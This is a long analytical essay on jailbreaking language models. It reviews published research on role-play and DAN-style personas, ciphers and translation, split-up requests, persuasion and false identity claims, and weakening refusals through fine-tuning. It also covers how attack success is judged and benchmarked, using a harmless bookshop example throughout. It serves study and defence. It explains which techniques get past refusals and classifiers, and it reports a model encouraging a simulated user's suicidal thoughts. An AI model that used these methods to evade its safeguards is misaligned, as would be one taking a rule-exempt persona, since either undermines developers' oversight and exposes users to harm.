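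A separate experiment tested every combination of scenario, persona and closing instructions. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average. Adding the instructions to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points. The instructions therefore raised compliance at least as much as the scenario did, which fits the usability test, because they help determine what the answer contains. The four settings were an academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and a historical case study. None resembles a novel or short story, so the figures apply best to pretended professional work.

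To find out what the wrapper changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They took the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of request, first without the wrapper (r) and then with it (δ), and computed

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that the model separates harmful from harmless requests as strongly as before, along the same direction, and a score of 0 means that no separation remains along that direction. When the wrapper had overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the model's reply begins. When the model refused despite the wrapper, the score at that later point was 0.26 to 0.30.

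Despite the role-play, the model's activations still marked the request as harmful, but this signal had mostly faded by the time the model started to answer. This supports the part of Wei and colleagues' account in which the model could refuse but a competing influence prevails. It doesn't show that this influence came from the training objectives.

Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations to undo the scenario's effect, and refusals increased. In the Llama model, refusals rose by 59.2 points for harmful requests and 33.5 for harmless ones. In Gemma, they rose by 74.6 points for harmful requests and 87.4 for harmless ones. At least part of the increase therefore seems to come from a general reluctance to answer.

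### Persona prompts and "Do Anything Now"

A persona prompt tells the model to play a character. The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which spread among ChatGPT users in early 2023. It asked ChatGPT to play DAN and repeatedly insisted that DAN didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. One version gave the character points and deducted some for each refusal. Wei and colleagues explain DAN by competing objectives, because it combines a dense set of instructions with a request that answers start with the character's name.

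Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags that users had given them. The label therefore largely reflects what users called a jailbreak, whether or not the prompt worked, though three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts agreed closely on which were jailbreaks.

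When Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreak prompts by similar wording, the original DAN and its near copies formed the earliest and most widespread group. It first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. Later groups added other devices, such as a claim that ChatGPT was running in developer mode, or a second character who always said the opposite of the first. About 79% of the accounts that posted jailbreaks posted only one.

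OpenAI's patches may have depended heavily on wording. Most of the prompts Shen and colleagues tested had almost stopped working on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT. But when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Rewording would have been less effective against a safeguard that detected the underlying request.

Shen and colleagues warn that the jailbreak prompts are hard to filter by meaning because most were close in meaning to ordinary prompts asking ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, had more success distinguishing jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones by model activations, which showed different patterns for each across several open models. They don't treat these patterns as the cause of a jailbreak. Some of the models had no safety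 training, so the patterns may well reflect features of jailbreak prompts rather than how those prompts overcome refusal.

Giving a model a persona is not in itself a jailbreak. A teacher might ask the endings model to describe Thornfield Hall to her class as Mrs Fairfax, the housekeeper in *Jane Eyre*. The bookshop's own system prompt might give the model a name and a fondness for crime novels. DAN is different because the character is defined almost entirely by its exemption from the rules. Some personas even made ChatGPT less willing to help. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the model wrote campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when a jailbreak prompt had given it a character with other interests.

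### Whether the assistant is itself a role

DAN's popularity encouraged the idea that a jailbreak reveals a model's true self. An assistant's politeness can seem like a mask if a few paragraphs of prompting make it rude or reckless.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chat model is always playing a part, and that the helpful assistant is one of the parts. Pretraining on novels, scripts, interviews and other text gives the model a huge stock of characters, and the context determines which one it continues. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model has to "think of" an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. No object was fixed at the start, and they argue that the same is true of the model's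 character. They describe this as "role-play all the way down", so in their view a jailbreak shows that the model can play unpleasant characters but doesn't expose "an entity with its own agenda".

On this view, a jailbreak moves the model from the role its developer chose to one the developer didn't want. The "true self" idea is partly right, because a jailbreak can reveal abilities the model really has. If the endings model recites the last chapter while playing a talkative librarian, the chapter was already in its weights. But the ability to recite an ending isn't evidence of what the model "really" wants.

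Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before safety training, and they offered a way of talking about them more than a measurement. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured three open-weight models that had been through that training. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged the activations for each role to get one point per role. The points varied most along a direction with roles like evaluator and reviewer at one end and roles like bard and hermit at the other, and the default assistant was almost at the evaluator end. They named the direction from the average role towards the default assistant the "assistant axis".

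Position on this axis affects jailbreaks. Without a persona, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a set of harmful questions. With personas designed to comply, the figure was between 65.3% and 88.5%. (The personas went in the system prompt, which users of most products can't edit.) Pushing the activations towards the assistant end brought harmful answers down, often because the model answered the question in a harmless way. Lu and colleagues then tried a gentler method, which sets a floor under the activations:

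h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer of the model, v is the assistant axis and τ is the floor. If the component of h along v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise h stays the same. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The method changes the model's activations but not the context x or the weights θ.

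Most of this favours Shanahan's view. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant, no single hidden character appeared. Qwen tended to invent a human with a birthplace and a career, Gemma preferred non-human identities, and Llama did each equally often. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma both drifted into mystical prose, which doesn't look much like a true self. The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When pushed along it, models that had only been pretrained were more likely to describe themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants.

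Safety training seems to set the assistant apart from other roles but, as Lu and colleagues put it, "only loosely tethers" the model to it. The model very rarely gave harmful answers when its activations were near the assistant end of the range. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance doesn't fully explain the harm.

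The models also drifted from the assistant persona when nobody was attacking them, especially in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature. In one test, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. This is a serious failure of the safeguards, but a real user in that position wouldn't have been jailbreaking the model, because she wouldn't have been trying to get around a refusal.

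### Codes, translations and fragments

Suppose a reader asks for the ending of *Jane Eyre* in a cipher that shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, and wants the reply in the same cipher. The endings model learned such ciphers in pretraining, but its developer wrote all the refusal examples in plain English, so the model deciphers the question and answers it. The output classifier can recognize endings only in English, so it lets the reply through, and the reader decodes it and learns that Jane marries Rochester.

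The cipher prompt is as clearly a jailbreak as any role-play prompt. It got past the model's safety training, which hadn't covered enciphered requests, and the text classifier, which couldn't decode them. A probe on the model's activations might work better than a text classifier, since the model has to decode the question to answer it.

An encoded request fails if the model can't read the cipher, because the reply is useless, or if the model reads it well and has been trained to refuse requests written in it. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) suggests that ciphers and rarely used languages probably lower the quality of the answers, and that these attacks may matter more as models get better at handling such text. Translation works similarly, when a model reads a language well but has had little safety training in it. Wei and colleagues also list many milder disguises, including swapped letters,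 synonyms for sensitive words, and words split into pieces for the model to join.

It is ordinary to ask a chat model to encode, decode or translate text. A puzzle fan might want help with a Morse inscription, or a student might want a review translated into Welsh, and no one meant to withhold either kind of help.

Suppose a woman in Lisbon asks the endings model in Portuguese how *Jane Eyre* ends, because she speaks Portuguese, and it tells her. An English reader who knows that the model refuses in English has his question translated into the same Portuguese sentence and gets the same reply. He has jailbroken the model, while she has only found a gap in the safeguard, because she wasn't disguising an English request. If the developer suspended both accounts for jailbreaking, it would be punishing her for speaking Portuguese.

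Splitting a request into fragments raises a similar difficulty. A reader could ask who is still alive in the last chapter, then who is married, then who has recovered some sight, and work out the ending from the answers. Someone writing an essay on the novel's minor characters might ask some of the same questions. A safeguard that judges one exchange at a time can't tell which of them is asking, so it would struggle to stop the first without also blocking the second.

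### Persuasion and false claims of identity

Some jailbreak attempts try to persuade the model to comply without disguising the request. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on chat models. They used seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of belonging together).

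For each principle, they wrote prompts that used it and control prompts of similar length and tone that didn't. Every prompt asked for help making one of six controlled substances. They ran every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter models in their makers' ranges. All three were set to reason before answering.

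The models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of those that applied a principle. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Commitment, in which the user first gets help with an easier request, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Liking, which relied on praise, raised it only from 19% to 26%. Compliance depended too much on the wording of each prompt for the principles to be ranked from these figures. An earlier study, which used easier requests and an older model, GPT-4o mini, found a much larger overall rise, from 33.4% to 72.1%.

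These percentages include partial answers, which left out details such as quantities. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the figures don't describe requests that models nearly always refuse. And since 35.3% of the control conversations got an answer, about seven in ten of the compliant answers in the persuasion group (35.3 ÷ 51.3) would probably have come without any persuasion. It is therefore hard to call any single answer in that group a jailbreak on the ground that the model "normally refuses".

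Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when an unfamiliar woman in the prompt asked, and 66% of the time when "your sister" asked. Both prompts first told the model that it was a chemistry student and then described someone walking up to it, so the experiment involved role-play as much as persuasion. It shows the effect of changing a relationship within a scene, but not what would happen if a user simply claimed to be someone's sister.

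The researchers use the word "jailbreak" inconsistently. In their summary, they contrast persuasion with "novel jailbreaks", which they say a malicious user doesn't need, while Meincke told Penn Today that people can "jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques". The second use fits the published definitions better, since none of them requires technical skill. Politeness is harder to classify, because people are often nice to chat models without wanting anything forbidden. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of people who attack language models, one participant describes writing to models formally and with correct spelling because, they say, it makes a difference. If careful writing can be part of an attack, you can't tell from the technique alone whether someone is jailbreaking.

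Nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models. Meincke and colleagues think models most likely pick up social patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts and help their families, and that training on human feedback strengthens these patterns. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that a model was more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured the request, but that a survey of AIs had no effect, which fits this explanation. They also said that newer models often recognise a persuasion tactic and then comply far less. In one prompt, they had to disguise the time pressure as a routine detail.

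False claims of identity work on rules that depend on who is asking. Suppose the endings model withholds endings by default but reveals them to anyone who has finished the book. A reader who hasn't opened *Jane Eyre* says she has finished it, and the model tells her about the wedding. The model has applied its rule correctly to a false statement. "Jailbreak" still seems a fair term, because the words she added turned a refusal into an answer and got her output that the developer meant to keep from people like her.

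More refusal training can't fix this, because the model would then refuse honest readers as well. The developer could go back to a hard rule, or check the claim outside the conversation, much as OpenAI vets security researchers before giving them a more permissive model.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage campaign whose operators were using Claude to help break into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, they told the model that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive testing, and they divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Real security firms request many of the same tasks, so the false identity made each one look routine, and the operators never gave the model the whole plan.

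### A taxonomy of seven families

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families by how they work. The classification draws on earlier ones and on an exercise in which 48 master's students in Rome attacked a small Italian-English model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian. The table applies five of the families to the endings model.

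| Family | As an attempt on the endings model | The same device in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | A user has the model play a librarian who recites the last chapter | A novelist asks for a scene at a book club |
| Privilege escalation | A user claims that the developer has switched the rule off | The developer really does change its rule |
| Persuasion | A user insists that every other chat model has told her | A student explains why she needs help with an essay |
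| Cognitive overload | A user buries the question among forty others | A teacher sends forty genuine questions |
| Encoding and obfuscation | A user writes the question in a cipher | A puzzle fan asks for help with a cipher |

The sixth family is goal-conflicting attacks and the seventh is data poisoning. Giarrusso and colleagues found that attackers often combine techniques, so they allowed a conversation to have more than one label. DAN would need at least two, since it assigns a persona and claims an exemption from the rules. It also isn't always clear which mechanism is at work. Wei and colleagues class "distractor" instructions, which surround a request with unrelated ones, as mismatched generalisation, while Giarrusso and colleagues class them as cognitive overload. The students' tasks went beyond jailbreaking in the narrow sense, since they included making the model state falsehoods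 and extracting its system prompt.

Data poisoning is the family that fits least well. In security writing, the term usually means tampering with a model's training data, which would change the weights θ and so fall outside the narrow sense of "jailbreak". But Giarrusso and colleagues describe their whole taxonomy as "prompt-based" and assume an attacker who can only send the model text. Such an attacker can poison only the context x, for instance by filling a conversation with misleading examples. That kind of attack belongs in the taxonomy, but "context poisoning" would be a better name for it. If the family also covers tampering with training data, that part belongs with fine-tuning and other changes to the weights.

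## When a jailbreak counts as successful

Researchers usually compare jailbreak techniques by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a specified judge counts as successful. The rate depends heavily on the judge's criteria. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others also require the answer to address the request or to be correct. Very few check whether the user could have found the same information in public sources.

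### Four answers to the same question

Suppose a reader sends the endings model the same role-play prompt about *Jane Eyre* in four new conversations and gets four different answers.

| Answer | Not a refusal | Addresses the request | Correct | Hard to get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't reveal endings, but I can tell you how the book begins." | No | No | No | No |
| "The last chapter settles Jane's future in a way that readers still argue about." | Yes | No | No | No |
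| "Jane marries St John Rivers and sails with him to India." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Jane marries Rochester, who has lost his sight." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The prompt succeeded three times, twice, once or never, depending on the standard. It never succeeded by the last standard, capability gain, because anyone can look up the ending of a novel from 1847. The result would be different for an unpublished novel whose manuscript was in the training data. Capability gain matters mainly for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

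The answer about St John is the hardest to classify. In the novel he asks Jane to go to India as his wife, but she turns him down, so a reader who believed the answer still wouldn't know how the book ends. The jailbreak failed in the sense that the reader didn't learn what the safeguards were meant to withhold. But the model should have refused, and with more accurate information about the book it would have given the ending away. An engineer checking whether safety training works should therefore record the answer as a fault, although someone estimating how much the prompt could reveal should not count it as a success.

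### How automated judges work

People can grade answers, but this takes time and money. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on having five people grade 1,361 answers. Most researchers therefore use software that takes the original request and the model's answer and returns a verdict or a score.

The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts any answer without one as a success. It would count the last three answers in the table as successes, including the evasion, and "I'm sorry to spoil it, but Jane marries Rochester" as a refusal. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled examples, or general language models given written scoring instructions.

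StrongREJECT is a set of 313 forbidden questions with a judge of this last kind. The judge determines whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Once both ratings have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

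Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to stop researchers from counting empty answers as successful jailbreaks. Earlier researchers had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored answers an average of 0.48 higher than human graders did, while StrongREJECT's judge scored them 0.01 higher.

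However, the formula has no term for correctness. The answer about St John is specific, and a judge that didn't know the plot would probably find it convincing too. A high score doesn't show capability gain either, because a person with internet access could answer the questions within an hour. Souly and colleagues chose them partly so that researchers could publish the answers safely.

### How far coarse judges overcount

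Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort responses into five categories:

- **Rejective:** the model refuses.
- **Irrelevant:** the response has nothing to do with the request, as when the endings model describes the end of *Emma* instead.
- **Unhelpful:** the response is on the subject but too thin to use, like the remark that readers still argue about the last chapter.
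- **Incorrect:** the response is definite but wrong or unworkable.
- **Successful:** the response has none of these faults.

Their judge compares each response with an "anchored reference", a list of the subject's key words and the points a full answer must cover. For *Jane Eyre*, the points might be the marriage, Rochester's blindness and the partial return of his sight. The judge can then check for these points instead of relying on a general impression.

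Liu and colleagues ran five attacks on four models, with 200 harmful requests, and had five graduate students grade the results. Averaged over all 20 pairings of an attack with a model, the success rates were:

| Judge | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Human graders | 11% |
| Phrase matching | 70% |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | 39% |
| StrongREJECT | 21% |
| Liu and colleagues' judge without the reference | 19% |
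| Liu and colleagues' judge with the reference | 10% |

The GPT-4 judge overcounted by about 27 percentage points, finding more than three times as many successes as the students did. The most common fault among the failed attempts was unhelpfulness, and incorrect answers were fairly rare. Coarse judges therefore seem to be misled more by vague answers than by wrong ones. Some judges undercount. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, counted only 2% as successful.

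The four target models were small or old (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini), and stronger models might give fewer thin answers. Another language model wrote the references, so a mistake in a reference could affect the grade. A judge that does well in one test may not do well in another. StrongREJECT's judge had agreed closely with human graders in 2024 but overcounted by 10 points here. The attacks and models were different, and the students may have applied a stricter standard.

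### Whether jailbreaking makes answers worse

An answer can pass every one of these judges and still be worse than the model would have given without its restrictions. To measure the difference, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, much as the endings model refuses to discuss last chapters. They did this with a system prompt, with further training, or by rewording sums so that they seemed to be about something dangerous. They then jailbroke the models and counted correct answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy lost:

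tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion weights) and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the eight was fine-tuning, which is a jailbreak only in the broad sense. The tax, meaning the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, was as high as 92%. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the attack succeeds, reduced the 70-billion model's accuracy in school mathematics by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. An attack that fills the context with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. The highest tax on Claude was 26%. They found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, and the largest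 Llama lost no less accuracy than the smaller ones.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which uses an automated search to find text that gets past the classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 2%.

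The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers. A weak model may misread a cipher and answer the wrong question, whereas a strong one decodes it and answers normally. In a check of three of the models, decoding success correlated closely with accuracy (0.79). Nikolić and colleagues tested no ciphers, so their larger models had less chance to benefit from this skill. PAIR, the attack that reduced accuracy most in their tests, can also damage the question. If the rewriting drops a number from a math problem, no model can recover it. Nikolić and colleagues knew of this risk and also ran a version of PAIR with instructions not to change the question.

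The tests also differed in ways that affect the size of the loss. For each jailbreak and set of questions, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and reported the best result. This fairly represents a persistent attacker but overstates how well a typical attempt works. Multiple-choice questions also limit the loss, because a model can guess. A model that normally gets 80% right but is reduced to guessing among four options still gets 25%, a relative loss of 69%. Open-answer mathematics questions don't have this limit, though Nikolić and colleagues also used multiple-choice biology questions.

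Neither team ran PAIR on a model as capable as Opus 4.6, which would be the most direct test. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, the average loss in performance was 40%, so the small losses may apply only to single questions. Still, both teams found attacks that barely reduced performance, and an attacker can choose those. Therefore, Zhu and colleagues' advice that developers shouldn't count on jailbroken answers being poor seems sound.

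### Why success rates from different papers rarely compare

Asking the endings model the same question repeatedly makes it more likely to give the ending away at least once. With a chance p on each attempt and K attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

One researcher might allow a single attempt and report a success rate of 5%, while another allows ten and reports 40% for the same prompt and model. The 40% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is roughly true when each one starts a new conversation.

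Published comparisons contain this mistake. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that a success rate usually counts goals, such as obtaining the ending of a particular novel, rather than attacks. They describe a paper that reported 89% for its own method, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31% for a rival, which had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. To see how much repetition alone can do, they sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

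The single-attempt rate isn't enough to predict the effect of retries, which also depends on how the successes are spread across requests. For example, two models could each give away the ending in 5% of single attempts across 100 novels. If the first has a 5% chance on every novel, ten attempts at each should produce about 40 endings. If the second always gives away the same five endings and no others, ten attempts at each still produce only five. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they raised the temperature. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but success within 49 attempts rose because more requests had at least a small chance of getting through.

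In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by phrase matching, but 2.7% when judged by a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria. The attack ranked first of the eight by phrase matching and last by the language model's judgments. Of 50 answers from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English.

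A change in the number of attempts reversed another ranking. An attack that rewords the request scored 64%, against 32% for one that sets it inside layers of fiction, but the rewording attack could generate up to 25 responses and the fiction attack only one. With a limit of five each, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. (The change also left the rewording attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal.)

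Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unaltered, 100 times each. It had answered none of them in a single attempt. After 100 attempts, all 50 counted as successes under phrase matching and half did under the StrongREJECT criteria. One author read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%, so repetition did get real answers, but fewer than half as many as phrase matching indicated.

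Using the same judge for every model doesn't fully solve the problem. If a model's true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the reported rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose two models each give away half the endings that readers ask for, and the judge is right about each model 80% of the time. For the first model, t is 0.76 and f is 0.16, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, t is 0.90 and f is 0.30, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models.

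Some requests in these tests aren't forbidden, so a model that answers them hasn't been jailbroken, even if the judge counts the answer as a success. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the prompts in that set counted as successes, depending on the model.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four flagship models

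Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs the same attacks on every model and checks its judge against human graders. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard* for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In summer 2026, they tested four companies' flagship models with requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

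A response counted as a success only if three automated checks found that it complied, was relevant to the original goal, and contained at least half of the harmful details listed for that goal. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak "universal" if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 goals in one of the five areas. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

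| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The gap between the two pairs of models is too wide for judge errors to explain easily. On 600 responses that people had also graded, the automated checks wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

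Those misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If they were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the checks missed 33%, it would score 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten jailbreaks did qualify in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. None qualified in biology on Grok 4.5, and the judge may be part of the reason.

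Timm and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were correct or made the user any more capable. They cite Zhu and colleagues' finding that the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve, but that finding comes only from Claude models, and the successful jailbreaks in Timm and colleagues' study were on Gemini and Grok. Differences in accuracy are very unlikely to explain a gap between zero and hundreds, so the ranking probably holds. It is less certain how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

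The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't rule out jailbreaks that work on only a few goals, since those never reach the threshold. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Zhu and colleagues tried that attack on three earlier Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts, and 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier.

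## What changes when the weights are changed

In the notation p(y | x, θ), a jailbreak changes the context x, while fine-tuning changes the weights θ. Either can turn a model's refusal into an answer, and someone who saw only the answer couldn't tell which method produced it. A broad definition like MITRE's covers both. The two differ in who can do them, how long they last, whom they affect and what the developer can do afterwards.

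### What a training step does

Fine-tuning starts with example conversations, each consisting of a context x and the answer y that the trainer wants. Software runs the model on an example and checks how probable the model makes y. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would make y more or less probable, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that helps:

θ_new = θ + η ∇ log p(y | x, θ)

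Here ∇ stands for the list of calculations, one for each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with. Pretraining uses the same kind of step on far more text.

Suppose the bookshop wants the endings model to write in its house style. It fine-tunes the model on a few hundred friendly answers about opening hours, authors and gift wrapping, none of which mentions an ending. Every example pairs a question with a helpful answer, so each training step makes the model a little more likely to begin its answers helpfully. Because the model uses the same weights for everything it writes, including its refusals, it may start to reveal endings, although the bookshop never wanted that.

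### The same refusal rate by two routes

A simple formula for the endings model shows the difference between changing x and changing θ:

P(refusal) = σ(4h − 3f)

The value of h is 1 when a request asks for an ending, and f is the strength of any fictional frame around it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Both h and f describe the context, while the 4 and the 3 stand for what training has put into the weights. The 4 makes the model inclined to refuse requests for endings, and the 3 makes it easier to win over with a story. (The formula is only meant for requests for an ending. With h and f both at 0 it gives 50%, and a model that refused half of all questions about opening hours wouldn't last long in a bookshop.)

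This model refuses a plain request σ(4), or 98%, of the time, so it is slightly stricter than the one in earlier examples. If a user puts the request inside a story with f = 1.5, the refusal rate drops to σ(−0.5), or 38%. The story doesn't change the weights, so the model still refuses 98% of the time when the next user asks plainly.

Suppose someone retrains a copy of the model and the 4 becomes −0.5. A plain request to that copy also gives σ(−0.5), or 38%.

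| Chance of refusal | Plain request (f = 0) | Request inside a story (f = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 98% | 38% |
| Retrained copy | 38% | 0.7% |

Framing a request as a story lowers the chance of refusal only for the person who does it, while retraining the model lowers it for everyone who uses the retrained copy, including people who have never heard of the refusal rule. The two effects also add up, so testing the retrained copy only with plain requests would not show how rarely it refuses requests framed as stories.

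A real model has no single number for its reluctance to reveal endings. A training step changes many weights at once, so retraining would probably change the 3 as well, along with behaviour unrelated to endings.

### How far fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat. They could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's service. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their main measure is the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

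Training on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama. A model can be expected to learn misbehaviour from examples of it, but 100 examples is very few compared with the amount of safety training they undid.

Training on harmless data also made the models produce more harmful responses, which was less expected. When Qi and colleagues trained the same models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting figure differs between the two experiments because they used different system prompts.) Dolly, another harmless collection, had a slightly smaller effect.

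In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in two newer open-weight models. They also used Alpaca, and compared training all the weights with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a much smaller set of added ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

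| Fine-tuning on harmless examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |

The training method matters a great deal. With LoRA and 100 examples, both models answered slightly fewer harmful requests than before. A small company adapting an open-weight model might well choose LoRA because it needs less hardware, so the 75.4% shouldn't be taken as typical. But LoRA's protection weakened with more data, at least for Llama. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B refused substantially less often after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though harmful training data did more damage.

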